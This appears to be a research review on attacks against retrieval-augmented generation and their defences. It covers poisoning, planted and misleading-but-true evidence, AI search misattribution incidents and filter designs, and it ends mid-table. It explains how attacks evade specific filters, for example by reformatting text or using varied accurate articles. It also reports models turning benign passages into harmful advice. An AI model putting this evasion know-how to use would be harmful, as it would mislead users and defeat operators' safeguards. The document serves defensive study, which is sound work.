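An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* that keeping attackers out of the collection isn't enough to prevent unsafe answers. They asked 11 models 5,592 questions that a model should refuse, first without passages and then with five paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

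Eight of the 11 models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and its unsafe answers went from covering seven of 16 risk categories to all 16. Telling the models they could also use their own knowledge made almost no difference.

Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, such as descriptions of famous malware, so the researchers had two models check the retrieved paragraphs. They counted a set as unsafe if both models flagged the same paragraph in it. Only 5.3% of sets were unsafe. The table separates the two cases for some of the models.

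| Model | Unsafe answers, no passages | With safe passages | With unsafe passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe passages are much more dangerous than safe ones, but they are so rare that 81.8% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers came from safe passages. Gemma's low rates of unsafe answers are misleading, because it was bad at using passages. It refused 22.2% of a set of harmless questions whose answers were in the text it had received.

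An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that came from safe passages and noticed two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. In one case, it turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases, it added dangerous details from its training, despite instructions to use only the passages.

The study proposes that safety training may not carry over to RAG. Developers train models to refuse a dangerous question on its own, whereas a RAG prompt asks for a summary of sources, and relevant sources may make the subject look acceptable. The study doesn't test this explanation directly. The prompts with and without passages also had different instructions, which could account for some of the change in behaviour. But even one passage could noticeably change a model's behaviour, and more passages made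 unsafe answers more likely, so the passages themselves seem to matter. Joren and colleagues' finding that models abstain less when they receive retrieved text is consistent with this.

This study used an ordinary encyclopedia with no planted text, so the only possible wrongdoer was the person asking. Some of the "unsafe" answers may have been harmless, because the rules covered things like tailored financial advice. An and colleagues accept that legal answers drawn from a collection of statutes, for instance, might not break any sensible rule.

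### When search confuses one name with another

The best-documented harms from deployed AI search involve Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. In several cases, the source web pages may have been accurate but about a different person.

In December 2025, a First Nation near Halifax cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after reading an AI Overview that falsely called him a convicted sex offender. According to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025), he later learned that the claim came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. If so, the articles were out-of-scope text, like the MisleadQA passages about a different Adams Township. MacIsaac lost the concert and said the false claim made him fear for his safety on stage.

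Tech Newsday's *Canadian musician sues Google* quotes Google's reply that it uses cases where its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context" to improve its systems. According to a Canadian Press report published by CKOM, the musician, Ashley MacIsaac, first said that Google had apologised, but claimed in the $1.5 million lawsuit he filed in February 2026 that it had not. No court had tested his claims when the Canadian Press described them in May. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026) reports that he dropped the suit on 29 July.

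Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, lost customers in a similar way. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, describes clients who cancelled in late 2024 because they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general. The state had never sued the company. In its complaint, the company valued the cancelled contracts at $388,000, according to Deccan Herald's copy of the report, and its chief executive said that competitors had repeated the false claim to potential clients.

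*Lawsuit Tests Defamation Law's Application to AI Hallucinations* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) notes that the sources Google cited mention lawsuits in the solar industry, but that Wolf River is not a defendant in them. According to the complaint, reproduced in *Wolf River Google AI Lawsuit* (2025), the first cited article never says the attorney general was suing the company. If so, the summary was unfaithful to its sources as well as incorrect, and comparing it with them would have revealed the error.

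Google's AI Overviews linked two publishers to scams after mixing them up with other companies that were under suspicion. A Munich court held Google responsible for the statements, although Google argued that users know to check AI answers against the sources. Google is contesting the decision (Jacqueline So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

All of these cases happened without an attacker. In the two North American cases, a concert organiser and some homeowners believed the summaries and made reasonable decisions based on bad information, but the people who suffered most were a musician and a contractor.

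### Accurate numbers without their conditions

In January 2026, a Guardian investigation found AI Overviews that gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without explaining that the ranges depend on age, sex, ethnicity and medication. Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* reports doctors' worry that people with abnormal results could wrongly feel reassured. The numbers may have been right for some patients, so the fault was leaving out these factors. The reports don't establish whether the retrieved pages lacked them or the generator dropped them.

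The reports describe a risk of harm but do not identify an injured patient. Google responded that it works "to make broad improvements" (Tom's Guide, *'We work to make broad improvements'*), and Gizmodo confirmed that the summaries for two liver-test searches had disappeared.

### Text planted on purpose

Most of the cases of deliberate planting involve false text. BBC journalist Thomas Germain used a personal website to publish an invented article about tech reporters' skill at eating hot dogs. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says Google and ChatGPT were repeating it within 24 hours. This was a demonstration and hurt nobody, but Germain also reports finding companies that manipulate AI answers about health and personal finance.

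Planting misleading content doesn't always work. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but posts on other topics mostly had no effect. An invented concept has no competing pages, which may be why the tools cited it. The same explanation would apply to Germain's hot-dog rankings.

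In China, companies sell this kind of influence as a service. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) ("The information contest behind an AI recommendation") describes how fake reviews and invented experts got a nonexistent smart wristband onto AI platforms' lists of recommended products. It also reports that false reviews influenced people buying coffee machines. The trade continued after it was exposed in March, and some firms now describe their work as improving how accurately AI models recognise a brand.

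This business may be the closest real-world equivalent of a misleading-evidence attack. The usual service starts from the client's own press releases and product descriptions, which could be entirely accurate and still omit every weakness. But the cases that reporters have exposed involve fabrication. None of the incidents described here is a confirmed attack that used only true text, perhaps partly because such an attack would be hard to distinguish from ordinary marketing.

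### Why laboratory rates don't give real-world frequency

For one question to a RAG system, the chance that planted text leads to a harmful decision is a product of several chances, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

P(harm) = P(system retrieves the text) × P(text misleads the answer) × P(someone acts on the answer) × P(the action does damage)

Laboratory studies mostly measure how often planted text misleads the answer, and many put the text directly into the prompt instead of having the system retrieve it. The same attack success rate can therefore correspond to rare or fairly common harm, depending on how often the system retrieves the text. As an invented example, suppose that retrieved text misleads the answer 60% of the time, that one reader in 20 acts on a misled answer, and that one such action in ten does damage. Harm then follows three times in a million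 questions if the system retrieves the text for one question in 1,000, and 300 times in a million if it retrieves the text for one question in ten.

Few studies measure deployed systems, and those that do measure different things. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacked support in the cited sources. The analysis measures how faithful the summaries are to their sources in ordinary use, whether or not anyone has planted text.

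A test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, came closer to measuring the effect of deliberate manipulation by asking about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were better than search engines at not repeating them uncritically, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. However, widely reported falsehoods are probably easy cases, because fact-checkers have already published corrections that a system can retrieve.

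## Why do filters that check one passage at a time miss these attacks?

A passage-level filter keeps or rejects each retrieved passage without comparing it with the others. It can catch text that is garbled, irrelevant, false or from an untrusted publisher. In a misleading-evidence attack, every passage may pass these checks, because the passages mislead through how they combine or what they leave out. Most published tests of filters use false planted text, so they provide only indirect evidence about attacks that use true text.

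### What the filters check

| Property checked | Typical method | Intended target |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual wording | Compute how improbable the text is under a language model | Strings computed to make the retriever select a passage |
| Relevance | Have a language model score the passage against the question | Off-topic passages that the retriever returns |
| Truth | Have a language model or fact-checking tool test each claim | False-content poisoning |
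| Harmful content | Run a classifier for hidden commands, abuse or dangerous material | Injected commands and toxic text |
| Source reputation | Compare the publisher or file with a list | Untrusted sites and unregistered documents |

Wording filters usually compute perplexity. For a text of *n* words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln P(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁))

where P is the probability that a language model gives each word after the words before it. Fluent prose has low perplexity and a jumble of characters has high perplexity, so the filter rejects passages above a threshold. That can stop attacks that add meaningless strings to a passage, but not false statements in fluent prose. As Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) put it in *TriShieldRAG*, "falsity is not a property any surface statistic measures". A misleading choice of true statements isn't one either.

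Relevance filters tend to keep passages that don't answer the question on their own, because many answers need facts from several passages. The filter in *FAIR-RAG* (2025) keeps any document about the right person or subject, even if it lacks the needed fact, and rejects documents about different people with similar names. This rule is sensible when no one has tampered with the collection, but it would keep both Ardenol passages.

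*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) includes a truth filter in which a language model deletes any sentence it judges incorrect. The model can only apply what it already knows, but operators use RAG mainly for questions that go beyond that knowledge. *Attacks by Content* (2025) instead proposes looking up outside evidence, including existing fact-checks, because misleading claims often recur. Neither method gives a reason to reject a true passage.

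Filters for harmful content look for text that is dangerous in itself. Detectors already catch injected commands at a high rate. Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025) write in *SafeRAG* that filters also often remove older planted texts designed to make a system refuse, since a passage containing only "I don't know" doesn't help answer a question. An accurate report of a drug trial contains no dangerous text, injected commands or empty refusals.

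### The structural argument

A passage-level filter is a function *g* that takes the question *q* and one passage *p*, and returns "keep" or "reject". The generator then receives

*E*′(*q*) = all *p* in *E*(*q*) for which *g*(*q*, *p*) = keep

Suppose *g* keeps every true, relevant passage. If the evidence set consists only of such passages, the filter removes nothing, and *E*′(*q*) = *E*(*q*). Better fact-checking doesn't help, because even a filter that judges truth and relevance perfectly passes the whole set. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, treat this limit as an assumption of their own filter, because a rule for single documents can't handle planted documents that are individually innocuous.

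The filter's decision depends only on the question and the passage, not on what else the retriever has returned. If a passage misleads in one evidence set and helps in another for the same question, the filter has to keep it in both or reject it in both. An operator could make the filter stricter, so that it also rejects some true and relevant passages, but it would still have this limitation.

The Ardenol trial of teenagers is such a passage. With the question about adults held fixed, consider three situations:

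| What else is known | Role of the trial of teenagers | Effect of rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| A large adult trial found no benefit, but it is missing from the evidence set | Misleads | Removes a false lead |
| The same adult trial is in the evidence set | Explains why the drug has a good reputation | Loses useful context |
| Nobody has tested the drug in adults | Best evidence available | Loses the best evidence |

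Whether the passage misleads depends on whether an adult trial exists and the generator has received it. Neither the passage nor the question contains that information, so no filter that uses only those two can tell the three cases apart.

The other filters have even less basis for rejecting the Ardenol passages, because both are fluent, accurate and harmless, and could come from respected journals. A strict relevance filter might reject the first-week report as well, because the report doesn't identify the people who took the drug. The generator would then have no evidence, and the system could abstain, which is better than answering yes. But the user would still not learn about the trial of 2,400 adults, because a filter can only remove passages from the set it receives.

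A filter that checks one passage at a time also misses one-sided selection, because an argument for a carbon tax reads the same whether or not the evidence set includes the arguments against it. If the filter rejected that argument for being one-sided, it would have to reject the opposing arguments too, leaving the generator with very little evidence.

The problem is that these filters decide on each passage separately, not that they read passages one at a time. The Grounded Monitor also labels posts separately, but it combines the labels for the whole feed before it raises an alarm.

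### Where the argument stops

The argument assumes that the filter keeps every true and relevant passage, but a filter that compares each passage with the question may reject an out-of-scope passage as irrelevant. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much this kind of check helps. They had a language model score each candidate document from 0 to 5 for relevance, then gave the generator the five highest-scoring documents instead of the first five.

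They ran the test with five open-weight models. Average accuracy rose from 65.4% to 68.7% on questions whose web results conflicted, and from 34.5% to 37.2% on ordinary questions answered from Wikipedia. On questions about things that share a name, it rose only from 17.3% to 18.4%. Scores on this set are low because an answer must include every correct option and no wrong one. The gains are modest but probably not due to chance, although one model, Mistral 7B, did slightly worse on the questions with conflicting web results. The question sets all mix several kinds of bad passage, so the figures don't give separate results for true passages about the wrong thing.

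The experiment also suggests that a filter can sometimes restore a missing passage. Many systems retrieve more candidates than they pass to the generator. When the filter rejects one near the top, a lower-ranked candidate takes its place, and this may be the passage that the attacker had pushed below the cut. Lee and colleagues found the largest gains on conflicting results when only three documents fitted in the prompt. Accuracy rose by 11.4 points with Llama 3.1 70B and by 7.6 with Mistral 7B. When ten fitted, nearly every candidate was included anyway, and the gains shrank to 2.1 and 1.3 points. So a filter can undo evidence displacement if the displaced passage is still among the retrieved candidates, but not if the retriever never returned it or the collection never held it.

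Source checks are a different kind of exception to the argument, because they use information from outside the text. A blocklist can exclude an accurate but selective article published by a company with a history of planting material. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested several layers of defence in a system that answers questions about building rules. The most effective layer excluded any document missing from a register of known files, without examining its content. This kept every planted passage out of the retrieved text, but some attacks still succeeded through summaries that the system had written when it first indexed the planted documents.

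The register can't distinguish a planted new document from a genuine new amendment, and amendments are what users of building rules most need to see. Lists of reputable publishers have a similar drawback. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a system discarded search results from unreliable sources and checked users' claims against the rest. It produced much less misinformation, but it also treated true claims as doubtful too often. No source check helps when the attacker selects accurate articles from good publishers.

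These exceptions matter in practice. Filters that check one passage at a time can miss misleading-evidence attacks, but an operator who removed them for that reason would be exposed to cruder attacks as well.

### A false claim spread over several documents

*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, September 2026) tested an attack close to the kind that single-passage filters miss. Several plausible documents each give some support to the same false answer, and the attack relies on the generator reading a few of them together. The researchers tested 108 configurations, combining two question sets, three retrievers, three retrieval depths, three arrangements of databases and two generators, and used regression to estimate the average effect of each choice.

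Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the attack success rate by 7.6 percentage points and the chance that at least one planted document reached the generator by 14.1 points. It also made the generators abstain less often. However, in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, retrieving more passages did not generally make attacks more successful when the collection held many passages with the correct answer, because more of those reached the generator too.

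The databases had larger effects. Adding a second, clean database lowered attack success by 8.4 points and raised the share of correct answers by 12.4. Planting documents in the second database as well raised attack success by 11.0 points and lowered correct answers by 11.6, which cancelled the benefit. The clean database was a copy of the first and contained no independent evidence, although Pereira and colleagues describe it as adding diversity. It more likely helped because duplicating the clean documents gave them more places in the evidence set.

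The averages hide some variation. Embedding-based retrieval gave some protection overall, for example, but less on web questions when the system retrieved five passages.

The researchers also compared how visible the planted documents were, using a score they designed. It gives each sentence points for signs of manipulation, such as stating the false answer, using command-like wording or claiming official authority, and combines them across the document. Most of the text in the distributed attack scored as normal, while an earlier attack that stated the false answer directly triggered many more warnings.

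This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The score gives most weight to whether a document states the false answer, and the distributed attack was designed to state it less openly, so its lower score follows partly from how the score is defined. Computing the score also requires the attacker's intended answer, which an operator wouldn't have. A test with existing filters would have been more informative. A good fact-checker could also reject at least some of the documents, because they support a false answer and some of them state it. The study shows that weak support can accumulate across documents, but it doesn't show that true documents would have the same effect.

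### What filters catch, and what they remove by mistake

Two rates are needed to judge a filter:

miss rate = planted passages kept / all planted passages

false-alarm rate = honest passages removed / all honest passages

A filter can easily reduce either missed attacks or false alarms alone, for example by removing every passage so that no attack gets through. Yet 12 of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed did not include a false-alarm rate for the threshold in use.

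They ran their own comparison of ten defences on the same candidate passages. For general-knowledge questions, they used the false texts from PoisonedRAG, each of which begins with a copy of the question it targets. They then deleted only the copied question, and the retriever still returned 93% of the texts for their target questions. The table shows the rates for 40 questions before and after the deletion.

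| Defence | Compares passages with each other? | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | No | 100% → 100% | 0.5% → 0.5% |
| DRS (unusual embeddings) | No | 85.4% → 93.0% | 15.4% → 16.4% |
| RAGuard (fluency and similarity to the question) | No | 19.1% → 76.3% | 6.5% → 6.1% |
| RAGDefender | Yes | 4.5% → 17.2% | 2.5% → 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Yes | 0% → 7.0% | 14.9% → 15.3% |

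This RAGuard is a filter, unrelated to the dataset of Reddit posts with the same name. It did well largely because the planted text opened with a copy of the user's question, as did the planted text in at least eight of the 21 published evaluations. High detection rates in those papers may therefore reflect how one attack formats its text. Genuine articles rarely open with the user's exact question, so an attacker who plants them would probably not trigger such a filter.

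*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested a perplexity filter on five standard question sets. Such filters are designed to catch computed strings like those used in the AgentPoison attack. On four of the sets, the filter caught every AgentPoison passage and removed at most 7% of honest passages, but on the fifth it caught no AgentPoison passages. It missed 98–100% of PoisonedRAG's fluent passages on all five sets.

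TrustRAG, whose first stage groups similar passages and removes suspicious groups, was the most effective defence in that benchmark. On the standard Natural Questions collection, it reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 5%, and the filtering stage removed only 3% of legitimate passages. But when the researchers added more passages with correct answers, that stage removed 94–99% of legitimate passages. In the largest of these collections, the attack succeeded only 3% of the time without any defence. TrustRAG left that rate unchanged but lowered the share of correct answers from 89% to 73%.

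Honest passages that agree with each other probably look much like a coordinated attack. But the test may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers also put the target question at the start of every honest passage they added. Kumar and Sahaym used ordinary text and still found that TrustRAG's first stage removed 66.5% of honest passages on financial questions, though only 1.4% on medical ones. An operator would have to measure how often the filter removes honest passages from its own collection.

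Adding layers doesn't necessarily fix a weak filter. Mohanty and colleagues combined a screen for individual documents with a ranking by trustworthiness and a vote among three language models. The combination cut attack success from 79% to 1% against PoisonedRAG's original documents, almost entirely because of the document screen. When the researchers changed only the documents' formatting, the screen blocked none of the 500. Attack success was then 62% with all three layers and 56% with no defence. On HotpotQA, the figures were 85% and 86%.

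The two later layers failed together because both relied on an evidence set that the planted text dominated. They also caused the system to discard a legitimate document on 11 of 100 questions with no planted text, because the three models disagreed over harmless differences in phrasing.

### Tests on text that is true

Those miss rates are all for planted text that is false or malicious. There is less evidence on text that is true but misleading, and little of it comes from running a filter inside a RAG system.

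The models' scope judgments in MisleadQA indirectly measure how well a filter could catch out-of-scope passages. A filter based on those judgments would have let through more than a third of the misleading passages without removing any correct ones. Such a filter would be useful, although real documents often state their scope less plainly.

The closest evidence on one-sided selection is Wu and Saxena's fact-checking test, in which the planted sentences did better than the ordinary ones. If a truth filter built on that tool had any effect, it would have favoured the attacker's text. In the experiments on suggestive fragments by Hu, He and colleagues, the feeds that misled models had already passed a rough truth check, although that check was part of the attack and not a defence.

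Liang and colleagues come closest to a direct test of filters on incomplete evidence. They wrote 100 questions about Chinese news stories, and a full answer to each question needed facts from at least eight passages. They then added passages that all restated one true part of the answer. As the share of these passages grew, the systems' answers became less accurate and complete. One system also ran a compressor, which shortens the retrieved text by merging repetition. The compressor made the answers worse because it also removed details they needed.

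The same study tested advertisements that people had written into genuine news passages. A filter that checks whether a passage supports an answer barely changed how often the promotion appeared in the response. The compressor worked well here because it cut the promotional wording. The advertisements were not necessarily true, so this test does not clearly separate misleading text from false text.

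Only argument, not experiment, supports the expectation that wording, harmful-content and source filters will fail on true text. The argument is strong for an ideal filter, but a real filter might block some attack passages by mistake. For example, a wording filter might reject an accurate passage because a language model wrote it in an odd style. Researchers could measure this with little effort by running the common filters on MisleadQA's out-of-scope passages and on the 588 one-sided documents from the stance-poisoning study, and reporting how many honest passages each filter also removed.

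## Which defences examine the evidence as a whole?

A set-level defence uses the evidence set as a whole, or searches for what it lacks. Most published ones work with the passages the retriever has already returned. They use voting, group similar passages, or look for contradictions. These methods can limit the influence of a few planted passages, but they can't supply the missing Ardenol trial. A few methods run new searches, which could find that trial if the system has access to it.

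### Answering from each passage separately

Standard RAG puts every passage into one prompt, so a planted passage can change how the model reads the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced a defence called RobustRAG that prevents this by isolating the passages and then combining the answers:

1. The software splits the evidence set into groups, usually of one passage each.
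2. The generator answers the question from each group alone, or replies that it doesn't know.
3. The software extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a keyword within one answer adds nothing to its count.
4. The generator writes the final answer from the most common keywords, without seeing any passages.

Counting keywords lets the software treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as the same answer. For longer texts, a variant adds up the probabilities the model gives each possible next word across the groups.

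The researchers tested the defence with ten passages, one of them planted. With a small Llama 2 model and questions about recent news, the defence cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 76% to 11% and raised accuracy under attack from 9% to 64%.

RobustRAG also comes with a guarantee, which is simplest for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the attacker controls *m* passages. Among the answers from the other passages, the leading option has *v*₁ votes and the runner-up has *v*₂. The attacker can add at most *m* votes to the runner-up, so the leading option is certain to win if

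*v*₁ − *v*₂ > *m*

With one planted passage in ten, the guarantee covered a correct answer for 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer ones. It holds whatever the planted passage says, even if that text is true, but it requires enough honest passages that each lead to the right answer. Xiang and colleagues point out that if useful honest passages don't outnumber malicious ones, even a person couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone.

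### A vote among five passages

Suppose a system retrieves five passages about whether Ardenol prevents migraine in adults, and the correct answer is no. A useful passage reports the adult trial, and a misleading one leads the generator to answer yes.

| Evidence set | "No" | "Yes" | "Don't know" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 useful, 2 misleading | 3 | 2 | 0 | Correct |
| 2 useful, 1 off-topic, 2 misleading | 2 | 2 | 1 | Tie |
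| 2 useful, 3 misleading | 2 | 3 | 0 | Wrong |
| 2 useful, 3 that mislead only in combination | 2 | 0 | 3 | Correct |

With two misleading passages and three useful ones, the honest margin is 3 − 0 = 3, which is greater than 2, so the guarantee holds. If one honest passage is off-topic, the margin falls to 2 and the guarantee fails, even though the attacker has added nothing more. With three misleading passages, the attacker has more votes.

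Tests with false text show the same decline. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on RobustRAG on questions from Natural Questions, using a small Llama 3.1 model. The attack success rate was 27% at a poisoning rate of 20%, 46% at 40%, and 63% at 60%.

Voting on passages read separately might protect well against fragments that mislead only in combination, because the generator never reads two of them together and so can't join them into a story. But isolation also blocks sound conclusions that need several passages, as in the example of the gate and the alarm. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder questions into parts. They also tried larger groups. Putting three passages in each group recovered a seven-point loss of ordinary accuracy on one question set, but left fewer votes, so each planted passage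 could spoil a larger share of them.

Isolation could make out-of-scope passages more harmful. The models in MisleadQA rarely followed such a passage when they could compare it with the correct one. Isolation prevents that comparison because the model reads each passage separately, and its answers are then combined by vote. With one correct passage and one out-of-scope passage, the vote would be tied on more than a quarter of the questions.

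### Choosing a typical combination

Answering from every passage separately is slow. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate answers with a calculation on embeddings. The system retrieves eight passages and computes an embedding for each of the 56 possible combinations of three. It then finds the smallest sphere that is centred on one of these embeddings and contains more than half of them, and selects the combination at the centre. It averages the embeddings of the three passages in that combination, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and the generator answers from the average.

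The guarantee assumes that most combinations contain no planted passage. This is stricter than assuming that most passages are honest. For *K* passages, *m* of them planted, and combinations of size *n*, the condition is

C(*K* − *m*, *n*) > ½ × C(*K*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With eight passages and one planted, 35 of the 56 combinations are clean, so the condition holds. With two planted, only 20 are clean and it fails. In the five-passage example, using combinations of two, a single misleading passage leaves six of ten combinations clean, but two leave only three. A simple vote could still have given the correct answer with two misleading passages.

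The proof also assumes that the clean and poisoned combinations have clearly different embeddings. This is doubtful for misleading true text, because descriptions of a trial of teenagers and a trial of adults can have very similar embeddings. Even when the assumption holds, the proof limits how far the selected meaning can shift but does not guarantee that the answer is correct. For one small model under PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, the average limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. This allows a large change in meaning, since 90 degrees means no similarity.

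PRA-RAG did better in tests than its guarantee alone would suggest. With Mistral 7B and one planted passage in eight, it cut attack success on Natural Questions from 46% to 1%, compared with 9% for RobustRAG. But on HotpotQA, whose questions often need several passages, PRA-RAG answered only 37% correctly under attack, while RobustRAG answered 56%. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question on both datasets, and RobustRAG took about 26. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of passages. With 16 passages, PRA-RAG took 68 seconds per question on Natural Questions, or 11 if it checked a random sample of 200 combinations.

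### When passages agree

TrustRAG and GRADA both measure how similar the passages are to each other, but they draw opposite conclusions from similarity.

TrustRAG treats close similarity as a sign of attack because attackers often generate several versions of the same false text, which have nearly identical embeddings. The system divides the passages into two groups by embedding and removes a group if its members are too similar. It also measures how much wording the passages share, to avoid discarding legitimate passages grouped with a single planted one. The language model then generates relevant information from its training, compares it with the remaining passages, and selects the source it rates as more reliable.

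That further stage provides much of the protection when there is only one planted passage. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, grouping alone left PoisonedRAG's success rate at 50%, while both stages together reduced it to 9%. At a poisoning rate of 100%, the full system still answered 83% of questions correctly. The model could answer 70% of them without any passages, so its memory probably supplied many of the correct answers. Memory would give much weaker protection for questions about private documents or recent events.

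GRADA treats similarity as a sign of reliability. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, observed that an attacker's text closely resembles the question but not the honest passages. They build a graph in which each passage is a point and a line between two passages carries the weight

*w* = max(sim(*p*₁, *p*₂) − α × [sim(*p*₁, *q*) + sim(*p*₂, *q*)], 0)

The subtraction penalises passages that rank highly because they are similar to the question *q*, and α sets the size of the penalty. Each passage then repeatedly passes part of its score to its neighbours, as web pages do in Google's PageRank, so passages with many strong links rise in the ranking and isolated ones fall. The system starts with ten passages and keeps the five ranked highest.

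GRADA lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 55.7% to 3.0% with GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions. It took about 0.05 seconds and needed no extra calls to a language model. But the main tests planted only one document per question. Zheng and colleagues argue that software could merge an attacker's repeated texts into one beforehand, though they acknowledge that GRADA relies on planted passages being a minority and weakens as their number grows.

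An attacker who supplies several varied articles could exploit this assumption. Suppose the evidence set contains three accurate accounts of the Ardenol trial in teenagers, written by different people, and one report of the trial in adults. The three accounts resemble each other, so GRADA would tend to rank them higher and the adult trial lower. TrustRAG might recognise near-copies, but it is less likely to remove accounts that differ in wording and detail. All three accounts rest on one trial, but measuring their similarity can't show whether their evidence is separate.

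Attacks on TrustRAG succeeded between 1% and 9% of the time in a test that varied the meaning, logic and style of the planted texts. Those texts were still false, so the model could detect them using its own knowledge, but that knowledge gives it no reason to reject an accurate account of a trial.

### Explaining conflicts between dated passages

Some systems look for disagreement instead of similarity. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes one that compares each new passage with similar ones already in the collection and has the user resolve any conflict before adding the passage. It also shows a warning when the passages behind an answer contradict each other. *ConflictRAG* (2026) reports an F1 of 88.7% for detecting conflicts. A warning doesn't establish which passage is right, and sometimes both are, as when a 2015 guideline recommends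 50 mg of a drug and a 2026 guideline recommends 100 mg because the advice changed.

EvoTrustRAG, the defence by Nie and colleagues that reduces unsupported claims by answering fewer questions, tries to establish why passages disagree. A language model extracts each stated fact with its date and supporting text, and groups incompatible values for the same fact. For each conflicting pair, the system scores three explanations: a real update, suspicious support for one value, or suspicious support for the other. The score for a real update is

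update score = clarity of the time order × evidence of a specific change

Both factors run from 0 to 1. If the two guidelines have clear dates but no passage describes a revision, the time order may score 1 while the evidence of a change scores close to 0, so the update score is close to 0. This prevents an attacker from succeeding just by adding a recent date. The system treats the support for a value as suspicious if the supporting passages seem to repeat one story or don't fit the related facts.

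The system accepts an explanation for a conflict only if its score is high and clearly ahead of the next one. If the conflict comes from a real update, the system keeps both values and marks the older one as historical. If a value is suspicious, the system moves it out of the main evidence but keeps its source text for inspection. If no explanation is accepted, the system labels the conflict unresolved and keeps both values, and a final check rejects any answer that picks one without mentioning the conflict.

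Accuracy rose from 48.2% with standard RAG to 79.1% on questions about past values, and from 42.0% to 76.8% on questions about the change itself. These figures suggest that the method could help when some passages are true but from the wrong year, if the evidence also includes a passage from the right year. The overall advantage over earlier methods is smaller. On existing sets of conflicting passages, the method was on average only 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the strongest competitor, which answered a larger share of the questions by 7.1 points.

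Nie and colleagues also built 2,400 test conflicts with known causes. The system recognised 83.4% of real updates and mistook 7.4% of manipulations for updates. When attackers invented dates, events and supporting details, and wrote the text to satisfy the scoring rules, that error rate rose to 16.0%, and the attack success rate rose from 12.8% to 23.1%. The competing methods made the same error in at least 31.2% of cases.

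EvoTrustRAG needs the retrieved passages to conflict visibly and to include at least one alternative that isn't misleading. The two passages in the Ardenol set meet neither condition. Because they don't contradict each other, the system would skip the analysis and answer as usual.

### Searching for what is missing

*Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026) looks for evidence outside the original set. It lists the competing answers and what would have to be true for each to be correct. It then picks an unresolved premise that would distinguish between the answers and writes a search query for it. After reading the results, it can run one more search using any new name or rule it has found. It answers only if the documents complete a chain from the question to the answer, and otherwise abstains.

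In the Ardenol example, the competing answers would be yes and no, and the unresolved premise would be whether the drug works in people over 18. A search for trials in adults could find the missing trial even if a search about migraine prevention had ranked it too low.

Searching with new wording also counters evidence displacement. An attacker can fill the top results for the user's question with copies of one claim, but the copies, however many there are, cannot displace a document that ranks above all of them in the new search. A search that only rephrases the user's question would probably return more copies, which may partly explain Corrective RAG's poor result on political claims.

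The test used 48 cases about fictional people, archives and storage rules, so the model couldn't answer from memory. Each case began with a provisional notice and several coordinated pages that supported the same false answer. The official record was in the collection but not in the original evidence set. In half the cases, one record settled the question. In the rest, the system needed to use an archive or rule revealed in that record for a second search.

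Zhao and colleagues compared the method with ordinary query expansion, in which the same model writes searches for relevant material. Both started with the same documents, got two searches with three results each, and used the same rules for answering.

| Method | Correct, one record needed | Correct, two records needed | Wrong answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates-RAG | 24 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 0 |
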